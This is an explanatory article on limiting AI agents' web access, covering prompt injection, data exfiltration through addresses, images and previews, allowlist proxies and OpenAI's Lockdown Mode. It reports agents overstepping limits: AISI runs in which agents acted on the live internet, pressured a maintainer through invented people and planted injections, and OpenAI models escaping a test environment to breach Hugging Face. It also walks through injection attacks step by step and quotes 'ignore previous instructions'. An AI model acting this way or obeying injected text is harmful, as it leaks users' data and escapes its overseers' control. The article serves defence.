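# Restricting Web Access for AI Systems in Sensitive Work: Security Gained and Usefulness Lost

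## How web access exposes an AI system to attack

An AI system has web access when software lets its language model search the internet and fetch pages while working on a task. The model can then read this morning's prices, a new court ruling or a supplier's documentation, rather than relying only on its training data and what the user supplies. Developers call such software "tools", and they call a system that also takes actions through its tools an agent.

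Web access exposes an AI system to attack because anyone can publish a page, and the page can contain text that diverts the model from its task. Each page request also sends whatever the model wrote into the address to someone else's server. These risks matter little for casual questions but much more in a sensitive workflow, a task in which the system holds data, credentials or powers whose misuse would do serious harm, such as a law firm's case files or the keys to a company's servers. Security engineers disagree about how to protect these workflows. Some would remove live web access altogether, some would limit it to certain domains or addresses, some would keep it separate from the private data, and some would leave it open and rely on models that resist manipulation.

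### Text in, requests out

A language model works from its context, a single stretch of text that holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and anything the tools return. When a tool fetches a web page, it adds the page's text to the context, so whoever wrote the page has written part of the model's input.

A tool that can only read web pages can also send data out through the addresses it requests. This outbound risk is easier to miss than the inbound one because fetching a page feels like reading. To fetch a page, the tool must send a request containing the page's full address. The domain determines whose server receives the request, and the path and query can hold almost any string of characters. OpenAI pointed out in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) that websites routinely log the addresses visitors request. Security engineers call any outbound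 network request egress.

Suppose an assistant has access both to a user's mailbox and to the web. An attack could run like this:

1. The user asks for a summary of a page about conference hotels.
2. The tool fetches the page. Somewhere in it, in white letters on a white background, is a paragraph for AI systems: before summarising, find the latest invoice in the mailbox, then load an address on the attacker's domain with the customer's name and the total added at the end.
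3. The model treats the paragraph as part of its job. It finds the invoice and composes the address, private details included.
4. The tool requests that address. To the software this is an ordinary page load.
5. The attacker opens the server's log and reads the name and the total.

The user still gets the summary of hotels and may never notice anything, particularly if the request happens in the background while an image loads. The paragraph in step 2 is a prompt injection, which is text that gets a system reading it to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Specialists often call this "indirect" prompt injection when the text arrives in a page or document. Step 4 is exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it.

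Researchers keep finding that data can leave through features that don't look like browsing. ChatGPT once displayed images from any address, so an injection could leak the user's data by having the model encode it in an image address. *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* (Willison, 2023) describes the first fix, a check on each image address before display. Apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch a preview of any link in a message, and the security firm PromptArmor showed that this can leak data as soon as the agent replies, before anybody clicks.

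Willison, a software developer, has gathered many more cases in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2026). In September 2025, Abi Raghuram hid white text in a PDF that got the agent in Notion, a workplace notes product, to read a client list, put company names and revenue figures into a web address, and submit that address as a web search query. A ban on outbound queries would have stopped the leak, but a ban on reading web pages would not have kept out the injection, because it came from a document. In a May 2026 case involving email, Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Opening such a message loaded images from outside servers, which could leak download links for the user's files.

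An attacker can also extract private data from an AI system that has no access to a mailbox. In July 2026 Willison reported a demonstration by Ayush Paul, who built a web page that got Anthropic's assistant Claude to reveal its user's name, home city and employer through the links it followed. Claude had those details from its memory of earlier conversations. Anthropic has since fixed that vulnerability.

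### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The name prompt injection comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form ends up running as a database command. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he chose the name because both attacks arise from mixing trusted and untrusted text. Database programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as a command. A language model, however, receives the developer's rules, the user's question and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens (word fragments), and nothing in that sequence enforces a difference in authority between them.

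Developers can label page text by wrapping it in tags and telling the model to treat everything between them as data, but an attacker who guesses the closing tag can write it into the page. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for people who build on its browser, suggests a sturdier variant that encodes the untrusted text so that no recognisable tag survives, which adds about a third to the text's length. The documentation lists both methods as probabilistic guardrails. They make the model less likely to obey instructions planted in a page, but they still depend on the model following the developer's instruction about the label. Google states there that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model itself. The alternative is a deterministic control, a restriction that ordinary software enforces outside the model and that text on a page cannot override.

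Willison wrote in 2025 that there was a "very good chance" that a model would obey a web page telling it to email out private data. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026) reports a much lower rate of compliance. The researchers took 100 injected instructions from real web pages, gave each page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 runs. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs when the page was reduced to plain text (8% for small models). The figure was 1.1% when the page's HTML was intact, probably because the HTML shows that the text was hidden from human readers, which is a strong hint that something is wrong.

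I would not read 3.9% as the risk from a competent attacker, and nor do the researchers offer it as one.

The prompts were mostly crude, written by site owners without a particular model in mind, and the task was only to summarise, with no tools to misuse. The average matters less than the six runs in which the model stated that the page contained a malicious instruction and then followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German. Whether newer models resist attacks built for them is a separate dispute, with its own evidence.

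### How common injections are on public pages

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026) describes a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. The researchers first looked for pages containing familiar phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", but most of the matches were articles about prompt injection. They then had Google's Gemini model classify the intent of each suspicious passage, and people reviewed the results.

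Most of what remained was not criminal. Site owners had planted pranks that change an assistant's tone, notes on how to summarise the page properly, promotions for their own businesses, and traps for unwanted crawlers, including a link to a page that never stops loading. Google found only a small number of attempts at data theft, and the one it reproduced was a site author's experiment. A few pages contained instructions to delete all the files on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to work. Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

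The trade press has widely repeated that last figure, but Google gave no absolute count, so outsiders can't tell whether it means a few dozen more pages or many thousands. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot, and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. Site operators had put in four-fifths of the injections. Others found through two search engines for internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387. Of these, 13 were aimed at data theft, with nine targeting the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and four targeting other secrets.

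At that rate, an assistant that read a thousand random pages a day would meet about three injected pages a year, and almost certainly none that tried to take its data. But assistants don't read random pages, and both studies undercount injections because they search for known phrases in an archive that omits most social media and anything behind a login. They also miss pages that show their instructions only to AI visitors. Ayush Paul's page served the attack text only to software that identified itself as Claude's, so an archive crawler would have stored something harmless. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that researchers at the security firm Forcepoint saw the same injection templates on several domains and suspected organised tooling, though neither they nor Google found a sophisticated campaign.

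The counts are decent evidence that stray injections rarely threaten private data today, but they are of little use for judging the risk to a firm that an attacker has targeted, because the attacker only needs that firm's assistant to open one malicious page.

### Theft, corrupted answers and unwanted actions

An injection can do harm without any data leaving the system, by corrupting the system's answer. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,521 injections that try to manipulate reputations, including some that present a page as the authoritative source on a topic and 48 that promote a job candidate to screening software. This kind of attack needs only the inbound channel, and a stored copy of the page works as well as the live one. OpenAI acknowledges this in its help page for Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that limits ChatGPT's outbound requests.

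An injection can also trigger an unwanted action, such as a purchase, a deleted file or a message in the user's name, if the system is able to take that action. The same researchers counted 157 injections that contain destructive commands, including one to delete a database's table of users. Egress controls do not stop such a command if the database is on the company's own network.

One workflow can face several of these harms at once. In a PromptArmor demonstration of the identity checks banks run on new customers, an AI tool read a customer's personal data alongside material scraped from the web. The scraped material contained an injection that led the model to write an image reference with an address designed to carry data out. The application caught that output. If the injection had instead been an instruction to describe the customer as low-risk, the output would have contained no suspicious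 address to catch.

### Three conditions for theft, and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta", which covers only data theft, is a set of three conditions that together leave a system vulnerable. The system has access to private data, takes in untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. Removing any one of these conditions blocks the theft. Willison thinks external communication is usually the easiest to remove without making the system much less useful.

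An unrestricted web tool exposes an AI system to untrusted content and gives it a way to send data out. A sensitive workflow usually contains private data already, so adding such a tool brings all three together.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, or it can communicate externally or change anything outside the conversation, such as a booking or a database record. If a task needs all three, the agent must not act without approval from a person or some other reliable check.

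Meta describes how it would restrict some hypothetical agents. A travel assistant searches the web and knows the user's private details, so a person must confirm each booking, and the assistant may not visit web addresses it has composed itself. A research assistant that fills in forms and requests arbitrary addresses runs in an isolated browser with no saved logins and little private data. A coding agent with access to production systems keeps its powers, but a filter blocks text from untrusted authors. Meta also lets an agent's capabilities change during a task. For instance, an agent could browse first, then lose its outside connection before it touches internal systems. Designs that separate research from action develop this idea much further.

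The main difference is that Willison's conditions cover only data theft, while Meta's also cover unwanted actions, because they include access to sensitive systems and the power to change state. Willison welcomed that extension in his series *Prompt injection* (2025), but he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state "safe", even though an agent can do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the sensitive-systems property covers any system that matters to the user's security, and Meta changed the label to "lower risk". The reply answers the objection, but it means a designer must correctly decide which systems matter before the rule gives any protection.

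Human approval is the other weakness. Meta warns that a user may confirm a warning blindly. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers supervised a coding agent, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced an ordinary permission request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was arguing for its own automated approval system, but that interest alone is unlikely to explain such a low figure. Neither framework deals with corrupted answers, which Meta explicitly leaves out.

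### A ladder of web access

Web access comes in degrees, and the arguments over restriction are mostly about which of these a sensitive workflow should have.

| Level of access | What the system can do |
|---|---|
| None | It works only from the model's training and the material its users supply. |
| Cached pages | It reads stored copies, so no request reaches the page's owner. |
| Listed domains | It contacts only the domains on an allowlist, and software refuses the rest. |
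| Public addresses only | It fetches an exact address only if that address was known independently of the conversation. |
| Live reading | It fetches any page from the page's own server, at any address the model writes. |
| Logged-in browser | It reads, clicks and types in the user's own browser, with the user's accounts open. |

This order is approximate. An allowlist of three government sites is tighter than a rule admitting every public address, but an allowlist may be looser than that rule if it includes a site where anyone can open an account. Injected text can arrive at every level that admits web pages, and even without web access it can arrive in an email or an uploaded file, as the Notion case showed. The lower levels mainly remove the attacker's means of getting data out.

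The top level differs from live reading in what a misled agent can do. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, has an agent mode at this level. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledges that the mode's usefulness makes it a more valuable target. When Atlas launched, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, recommended a "logged out mode" for any task that does not need the user's accounts, and the logged-in mode mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Willison liked the logged-out mode but was less happy that ordinary users had to choose between the two, since they have seldom been good at judging such risks.

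## The case for removing live web access

The strictest response to these risks is to remove live web access from any AI system that does sensitive work, leaving it with only cached pages or no web access at all. Supporters assume that some prompt injections will succeed despite any defense, so they try to limit what an attacker can gain. Even an attacker who controls everything the model writes gets no private data if nothing the model writes can reach an outside server.

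### Why close the exit

The argument begins with the claim that nobody can reliably keep injected instructions from affecting a model. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist who found several injection flaws in Microsoft's Copilot assistants in 2026, has explained that inspecting text first does not solve the problem, because a model has to read the text to judge whether it is hostile, and by then the text is already in its context. TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot* quotes him as saying that "the content being inspected participates in the act of inspection." A second model used to screen text for the first has to read the hostile text too. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports his further point that a screener able to recognise a sophisticated attack would need to be roughly as capable as the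 model it protects.

Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found a related weakness, which Willison described in June 2026. They took requests that a model should refuse and added text in the style of the model's own private reasoning, including an invented policy that permitted the request. Models often accepted the policy. When the researchers removed the style but kept the meaning, the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The models apparently relied partly on style to identify who had written the text. These attacks came from the user, but someone writing a web page can also choose its style.

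Even a very good defence can fail against someone who keeps trying. Suppose a model resists 99.9% of prompt injections and each attempt is independent. An attacker who makes a thousand attempts then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one version of an attack will often resist similar ones, which helps the defender, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. Supporters of removing web access prefer a control that does not depend on the model's judgement.

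Willison's three conditions for data theft suggest where to put that control. An assistant that drafts letters for a solicitor needs the client's file, which is private data, and whatever the other side has sent, which is untrusted content. But it can summarise the file and draft the letter without contacting an outside server. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, again called the ability to contact outside servers the easiest of the three conditions to remove. That judgement fits work on documents the user already has. It is much weaker for a task such as checking today's sanctions lists, which requires live access, and researchers can measure how much usefulness is lost without it.

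### NVIDIA's tests of company agents

The best practical evidence for blocking AI agents' outbound connections comes from NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which spent six months trying to break into a range of agents, from simple coding tools to assistants that run all day. The company's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists four failures that the team kept finding in the agents it could exploit: anyone on the internal network could use the agent, the agent's tools could run arbitrary code, nothing restricted its outbound connections, and its passwords and access keys were in plain text where it could read them.

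Unrestricted egress helped the team's attacks in two ways. The team could send data straight out, or get the agent's machine to open a connection back to them and then work on the machine directly. Where a company had restricted egress properly, the team had to do everything through conversation with the agent, which meant keeping it on course, getting results past its output filters, and starting again whenever it began to refuse. NVIDIA reports that this slowed the team down and made its attacks less reliable.

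Instructions and model-based checks did much worse. The most common protection the team found was a system prompt telling the model to avoid dangerous behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking the inputs or outputs. The testers often got past these by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system. One agent wrote and ran code that gave the testers a connection to its machine.

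NVIDIA is reporting its team's experience, not measurements. It doesn't say how many agents the team tested or how often attacks succeeded with and without egress controls, and one of the sandboxes it recommends is its own product. Still, the claim that egress controls hindered attacks comes from the people who attempted them.

In the same tests, even when NVIDIA's team could not open an outside connection, it could often get credentials by leading the agent step by step into displaying them in the chat. This worked because the team could read the chat. Blocking the network matters more against an outsider who plants text on a web page, since that attacker doesn't normally see the user's conversation. But many companies connect an agent to a chat channel that hundreds of employees can use, and any of them could try what NVIDIA's team did. NVIDIA's remedy is to restrict who can talk to the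 agent and to keep lasting credentials out of its reach.

NVIDIA advises companies to block all outbound connections by default and then permit the few endpoints that the agent's tasks require. Its evidence therefore also supports starting with a closed network and allowing exceptions, rather than disconnecting completely.

### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

The research and advisory firm Gartner was similarly cautious about the logged-in browser, the highest level of access. In *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*, its analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts told companies' security chiefs to block all such browsers "in the foreseeable future", according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers — for Now*. The advice quickly spread beyond Gartner's clients. HKU's *Gartner* (2025), a notice on the University of Hong Kong's website dated 16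 December, passed it on and described the products as browsers that have built-in summarising and can complete tasks on their own.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists Gartner's reasons, which go well beyond prompt injection. An AI browser might enter a user's credentials on a phishing site, or book the wrong flight because of faulty reasoning. It also sends company data to the AI provider's servers, and employees might have it complete their security training. Gartner thought that companies with a low tolerance for risk might need to block AI browsers for longer, because agents will keep making mistakes even if security improves.

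Several of these problems call for different remedies. An approval step can catch a wrong flight booking, and a contract can govern how the AI provider uses company data. Both problems can occur without an attacker, and neither would justify blocking web pages for an assistant that can only read them. Gartner's expert advice was about a new class of product, and it is more persuasive for a browser logged in to an employee's accounts than for web access in general.

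Javvad Malik of the security training company KnowBe4 objected that blanket bans are rarely sustainable. He would have companies assess the particular AI services behind each browser and adopt them in stages. One practical reason to take his objection seriously is that an employee whose assistant cannot open a page can still copy the page's text into the chat, and any hidden instructions may come with it. The ban still prevents outbound requests, which is its main aim, but it doesn't prevent hidden instructions from reaching the assistant this way.

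### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has built the most prominent product based on this position, a ChatGPT setting called Lockdown Mode. It announced the setting for its enterprise, education and healthcare plans on 13 February 2026, in *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to business accounts that customers set up themselves. The details below come from the announcement and from OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*.

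| Function | With Lockdown Mode on |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Cached pages only. Search results may be limited, missing or out of date. |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary replies or fetch them from the web. Image uploads and image generation still work. |
| Deep research, which compiles long reports from many sources | Off, including shopping research. |
| Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off. |
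| Canvas, a workspace for text and code | Users cannot let code written there reach the network. |
| File downloads | ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, but it can work on files the user uploads. |
| Connected apps on personal and self-service business accounts | No live access to outside services, and no changes through apps, where these conflict with the mode's protections. |
| Connected apps in managed workspaces | Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. |
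| Memory, file uploads, sharing of conversations, use of chats for training | Unchanged. |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Network access unchanged. |

Lockdown Mode protects data mainly by limiting browsing to cached pages. In the attack on the hotel summary, the cached copy of the hotel page may still contain the injected paragraph, and the model may still obey it and compose the address containing the customer's details. But the browsing tool can only look for that address in OpenAI's store of pages. OpenAI's design sends no live request beyond its own controlled network, so the details should not reach the attacker's log.

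Agent mode and deep research have no comparable partial restriction. OpenAI says it disables a feature entirely when it cannot give "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety". Software can check that a page came from a cache, but it can't easily check whether a long series of clicks and form entries on outside websites has leaked any data.

Connected apps are harder to handle because companies depend on them. Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically switch off every app in a managed workspace, so OpenAI ranks the risks for administrators. It advises against any use of untrusted apps, and against letting ChatGPT make changes through a trusted app when an outsider might see the result, such as a comment on a public software project. Reading from a trusted app is less likely to send data out, but it can give the model sensitive material that an attacker could steal through prompt injection.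 An administrator who enables too many apps can undo much of the protection even if the browsing restriction stays in place.

Users with personal or self-service business accounts can also turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat in a couple of clicks and leave it on everywhere else. This makes the mode more convenient, because nobody has to change an account-wide setting to look up a train time, but it also means that the mode restricts the model more than the user. Memory stays on in both kinds of chat, so private details that ChatGPT remembers from earlier work could be available in a chat with live web access. Ayush Paul's attack on Claude took its data from this kind of memory.

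Lockdown Mode does not cover Codex, because OpenAI controls the coding agent's network access through separate settings. Coding agents often work with source code and access keys, which makes them obvious candidates for restriction. A company that turns on Lockdown Mode for its engineers has therefore not restricted the tool with which they may be taking the biggest risks.

OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leave, and it lists enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features, and undiscovered techniques as remaining risks. It also acknowledges that a malicious instruction in an uploaded file could still produce a wrong answer. Neither the announcement nor the help page reports a test of the mode against attackers, so the case for it depends on its design.

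Willison praised that design because the restrictions are deterministic and no AI system evaluates them. He also inferred that ChatGPT without the mode must lack robust protection against a determined data thief. OpenAI comes close to conceding this by labelling some network features in ChatGPT, Atlas and Codex "Elevated Risk" and saying that the industry has not yet fully addressed the risks they introduce.

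OpenAI nevertheless says that most users do not need Lockdown Mode. In February it described the intended users as a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. Dane Stuckey, its security chief, said in June that the loss of function was worthwhile for people at elevated risk. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* reported that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. It still recommended the mode to anyone who handles sensitive data in ChatGPT, a far larger group than the one OpenAI described.

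### Harmful actions without an attacker

Before 2026, the case for removing web access was almost entirely about attackers. In summer 2026, agents with internet access took harmful actions nobody had told them to take, which added a second argument.

The most detailed account is the *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It covers an exercise in July in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block cyber misuse.

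In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run. Unsanctioned actions occurred in about 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs and 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These percentages are weak evidence about the models in general, because one agent took most of the actions in one long sequence.

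In that sequence the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code, and it sent messages and files to real people to get them or their coding assistants to run what it sent. It also planted prompt injections for other AI systems. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases the outcome depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

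No outsider had injected anything into these agents, so a defence that looks for hostile text in web pages would have found nothing. But a limit on outbound connections applies whatever the agent's reason for making them. AISI drew a similar lesson and is building finer network controls into its simulated networks, like those it already had for its other evaluations. It will also require staff to justify internet access, which it previously granted by default. Willison was surprised that the agents had been running with no network restrictions.

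The conditions were unusual, though. The agents were supposed to be hacking, their filters were off, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. An assistant asked to compare two contracts is in a very different position. In some runs, a mistake in the task description also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent understood that the people were real.

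In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman, who runs the AI security firm Embroidery, says that an agent is unlikely to do anything criminal in the background of an ordinary chat, but that the risk rises dramatically when someone gives it a long, difficult task and walks away. ITPro also reports that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while conducting research, which came to light in September. If that account is right, agents can hack systems without being told to. Paul Cragg, the technology chief at the IT security company NormCyber, recommends putting the limits in the systems an agent connects to, since an agent without the power to delete production data will not delete it, whatever its instructions.

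The breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, complicates the argument. In July 2026, OpenAI models left a testing environment, reached the open internet and broke into the platform, according to MLex's *OpenAI issues technical report on Hugging Face hack* (2026). No attacker was directing them. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the models acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", which was a test of hacking skill. AISI's exercise allowed internet access by design, but OpenAI's environment was supposed to contain its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

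Removing web access improves security only if the agent cannot get around the block. A simple block will stop most of what an ordinary assistant might do, because the assistant is not trained to hack or being tested against a hard target. If an agent is highly capable, has a difficult goal and can run code, the company needs to test the block and watch for attempts to get past it, as it would if a person were trying to get out.

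### Injections that arrive without the web

Removing web access does less to improve the accuracy of the system's answers. Måløy demonstrated the problem with a Word document that copies its own attack into other documents. He disclosed it on 28 July 2026, 144 days after reporting it to Microsoft.

1. The attacker writes instructions in a Word document in tiny white letters, which a human reader will not notice.
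2. Someone uses the document as source material for a new report, or Copilot for Word finds it while searching the person's OneDrive, Microsoft's online file storage.
3. Copilot strips out the formatting before it reads the text, so the hidden instructions look the same to the model as everything else.
4. Copilot follows them. In Måløy's demonstration it halved the financial figures in the report.
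5. It also copies the hidden instructions into the new report. Anyone who later uses that report as a source can set off the attack again, even if the original document is gone.

No step in this chain needs an outbound request, so even a perfect block on outbound traffic would not stop the attack. The first document may well have come from the web. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) describes a case in which a compromised market analysis from the internet corrupts a company's financial report. But a person can download that analysis in an ordinary browser or receive it by email, so the attack can work even if the assistant has never had web access.

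Microsoft's attempted fixes support the premise that injection is hard to prevent. In early April it released a new version of the editing feature, which blocked Måløy's original wording but not a reworded attack. On 14 July it moved Copilot for Word to a newer model, and he had got past that fix by the next day. Microsoft says it has addressed his reported findings, but TechRadar notes that the same general type of attack still worked on the day he disclosed it. The Next Web's *A hidden line in a Word doc can rewrite your numbers* puts the number of paid Copilot seats at 30 million. Måløy has kept his exact wording secret, which limits the immediate danger but makes his results harder for outsiders to check.

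He had found similar problems in email. Hidden instructions in a message from outside could make Outlook's Copilot change meeting times in a daily summary, or tell the user falsely that the organisation was under cyberattack. They could also make it include internal material in a reply to the attacker. In that last case, blocking the assistant's web access would not stop the instructions from altering the reply or the material from leaking, because both travel by email.

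An injection can outlast the conversation in which it arrives. Microsoft (2026) described links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, including an instruction to remember something. In its example, a hidden instruction makes the assistant remember one cloud provider as the best choice for enterprise investments, so its later advice favours that company. Microsoft found numerous real attempts to plant such recommendations. Lockdown Mode does not switch memory off, and a biased memory can distort later answers even without a network connection.

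To guard against these attacks, Måløy advises Microsoft's customers to treat every outside document as untrusted, check their sources before drafting with Copilot, and review anything it has worked on before sharing it. That much checking offsets some of the time savings companies buy the tool for, but a firm that depends on correct figures has to plan for it, however tightly it restricts the web.

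### Data that leaves through another program

The leak in Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, shows how easily a company can overlook a way for data to leave its system. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* explains how a harmful instruction got in and how the data got out.

The injection was in a skill file, a reusable set of instructions that a user can find online and upload to the agent. Five of the file's 81 lines were malicious. When the user asked for a recap of the week's work, the agent opened the skill and followed those lines. It collected download links for the user's recent files, which anyone with the links could use to fetch the files. It then put the links inside image addresses in a Teams message to the user, which it could send without approval. When the user opened Teams, the program tried to load the images and sent the links to the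 attacker.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. When PromptArmor selected the more capable Claude Opus 4.7 instead of letting Microsoft's software choose between models, the agent searched more thoroughly and leaked more documents. The user could not have caught the problem by reading the agent's activity log, because the log never displayed the message's content. The trials show that the route existed, but five trials by a company that sells AI security services don't establish how often attacks succeed in general.

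Removing the agent's web browsing would not have stopped this attack, because the injection came in a file and Teams made the outbound request on the user's behalf after the agent had finished. The message also looks harmless under a quick reading of OpenAI's rule for connected apps, which permits changes that only trusted people can see. Although only the user could see the message, displaying it contacted a stranger's server.

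PromptArmor says the same kind of instruction can also arrive in emails to the user and in Teams messages from guests outside the company, both of which the agent routinely reads. It also warns that a scheduled task, such as a weekly recap, can repeat the theft with nobody present to stop it.

Closing this exit after the fact disrupts ordinary work. PromptArmor suggests that administrators block file downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, so that the agent cannot obtain the links. Users can then view the files only in a browser, without printing them or opening them in Word or Excel. Administrators could in principle block the same leak with much less disruption by stopping Teams and Outlook from loading outside images in messages that an agent has written, but they would first have to know that the exit exists. For a sensitive workflow, that means checking every program that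 displays the agent's output as well as the tools that the agent can use.

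## The case for allowing only listed domains

Some sensitive work needs the web, but only a small part of it. A bank that checks new customers against today's sanctions lists needs a few government sites, and a coding agent may need only the registry it installs packages from. A domain allowlist, which blocks requests to any unlisted site, suits this kind of work.

Allowing only listed domains, like removing web access, is meant to leave the attacker with nowhere to collect the data. In the attack on the hotel summary, the customer's details went to the attacker's own domain, which would not be on the list. The injected text could tell the model to put the same details in a web address on a listed government site, but they would then end up in the government's server log, which the attacker cannot read. The attacker needs a listed site that will store the data or pass it on, so how well the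 list protects a workflow depends mostly on whether it contains one.

### How software enforces the list

A developer could write the list into the system prompt, but a prompt injection might cause the model to ignore it. A check inside the agent's application is stronger, but it is incomplete if the agent can run code. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that the application can inspect a command before launching it but cannot see or control the programs that the command starts. Attackers often exploit this by using a permitted tool to call a forbidden one. NVIDIA therefore recommends having the operating system enforce the limits on every process, and it considers egress control one of three mandatory measures for coding agents.

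Anthropic built its coding agent, Claude Code, along these lines. The agent's commands, and any programs they start, run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment whose only route to the internet leads through a proxy, a program that relays requests. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, out of the agent's reach. To enforce a list properly, a proxy has to check several things:

1. It compares the requested hostname with the list and refuses anything that doesn't match. In the rules for Codex, which OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* sets out, an entry for one host matches only that host, an entry such as *.example.com matches its subdomains, and a rule that denies a domain always overrides one that allows it.
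2. It looks up the numerical address behind the hostname and refuses the request if that address is on a private network. Without this check, a listed name could lead the agent to a company's internal servers.
3. It checks the request's method, which indicates whether the client is fetching something or sending it. A read-only policy permits the methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS and blocks others such as POST and DELETE.
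4. If the site answers with a redirect, the proxy checks the new address in the same way. Otherwise any listed site that forwards visitors elsewhere would be a way out.

An attacker may be able to get around some of these checks. In DNS rebinding, someone who controls a domain's address records gives the proxy a harmless address when it checks and a private one when the connection opens. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. Looking up a hostname can also leak data. If a secret is put into a made-up subdomain of the attacker's domain, the lookup can carry it to the attacker's name server. NVIDIA recommends sending lookups only to designated, trusted servers.

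A more basic problem is that encryption can hide a connection's destination and whether it is reading or writing data. Claude Code's proxy does not decrypt traffic by default, so it relies on the hostname that the client supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox could use domain fronting, in which the visible part of a connection names a listed host and the encrypted part names another. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Network Proxy*, explains that Codex's read-only mode switches off SOCKS5, a general-purpose way of relaying traffic, because encryption hides from the proxy whether a tunnel is carrying a read or a write. A company can use a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but then it has to protect a program that can read the company's passwords.

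Listing numerical addresses instead of names would avoid some of this, but outside services change their addresses. For that reason, Podala Narasimha (2026) concludes in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* that rules based on numerical addresses are not enough. His design for agents that manage company servers blocks all traffic by default and typically allows only one external host, the service that runs the model. He reports no tests of the design.

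The proxy also has to cover every program that can make a request. GitHub acknowledges that the firewall for its Copilot coding agent covers only processes the agent starts through its command-line tool. It does not apply to setup steps or to MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to other tools and services. A company could write a careful list and still leave those programs free to contact any site.

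### Codex cloud's settings

Codex cloud, the version of OpenAI's coding agent that runs on OpenAI's machines, shows how these controls fit together. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a task in two phases. During setup, scripts with full internet access install the software that the task needs. OpenAI then removes any stored passwords and keys before the agent starts, and by default the agent has no internet access. An agent that receives an injected instruction therefore has the source code but no keys or internet connection.

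The setup phase is less secure because the keys and the open connection are available together. A malicious package installed then could steal the keys before the agent has read anything. This is an ordinary risk of installing other people's software, and restricting the agent does not reduce it.

A user who wants the agent to have internet access can start with an empty list and add domains, choose a preset called "Common dependencies", or allow all domains. The user can also limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests.

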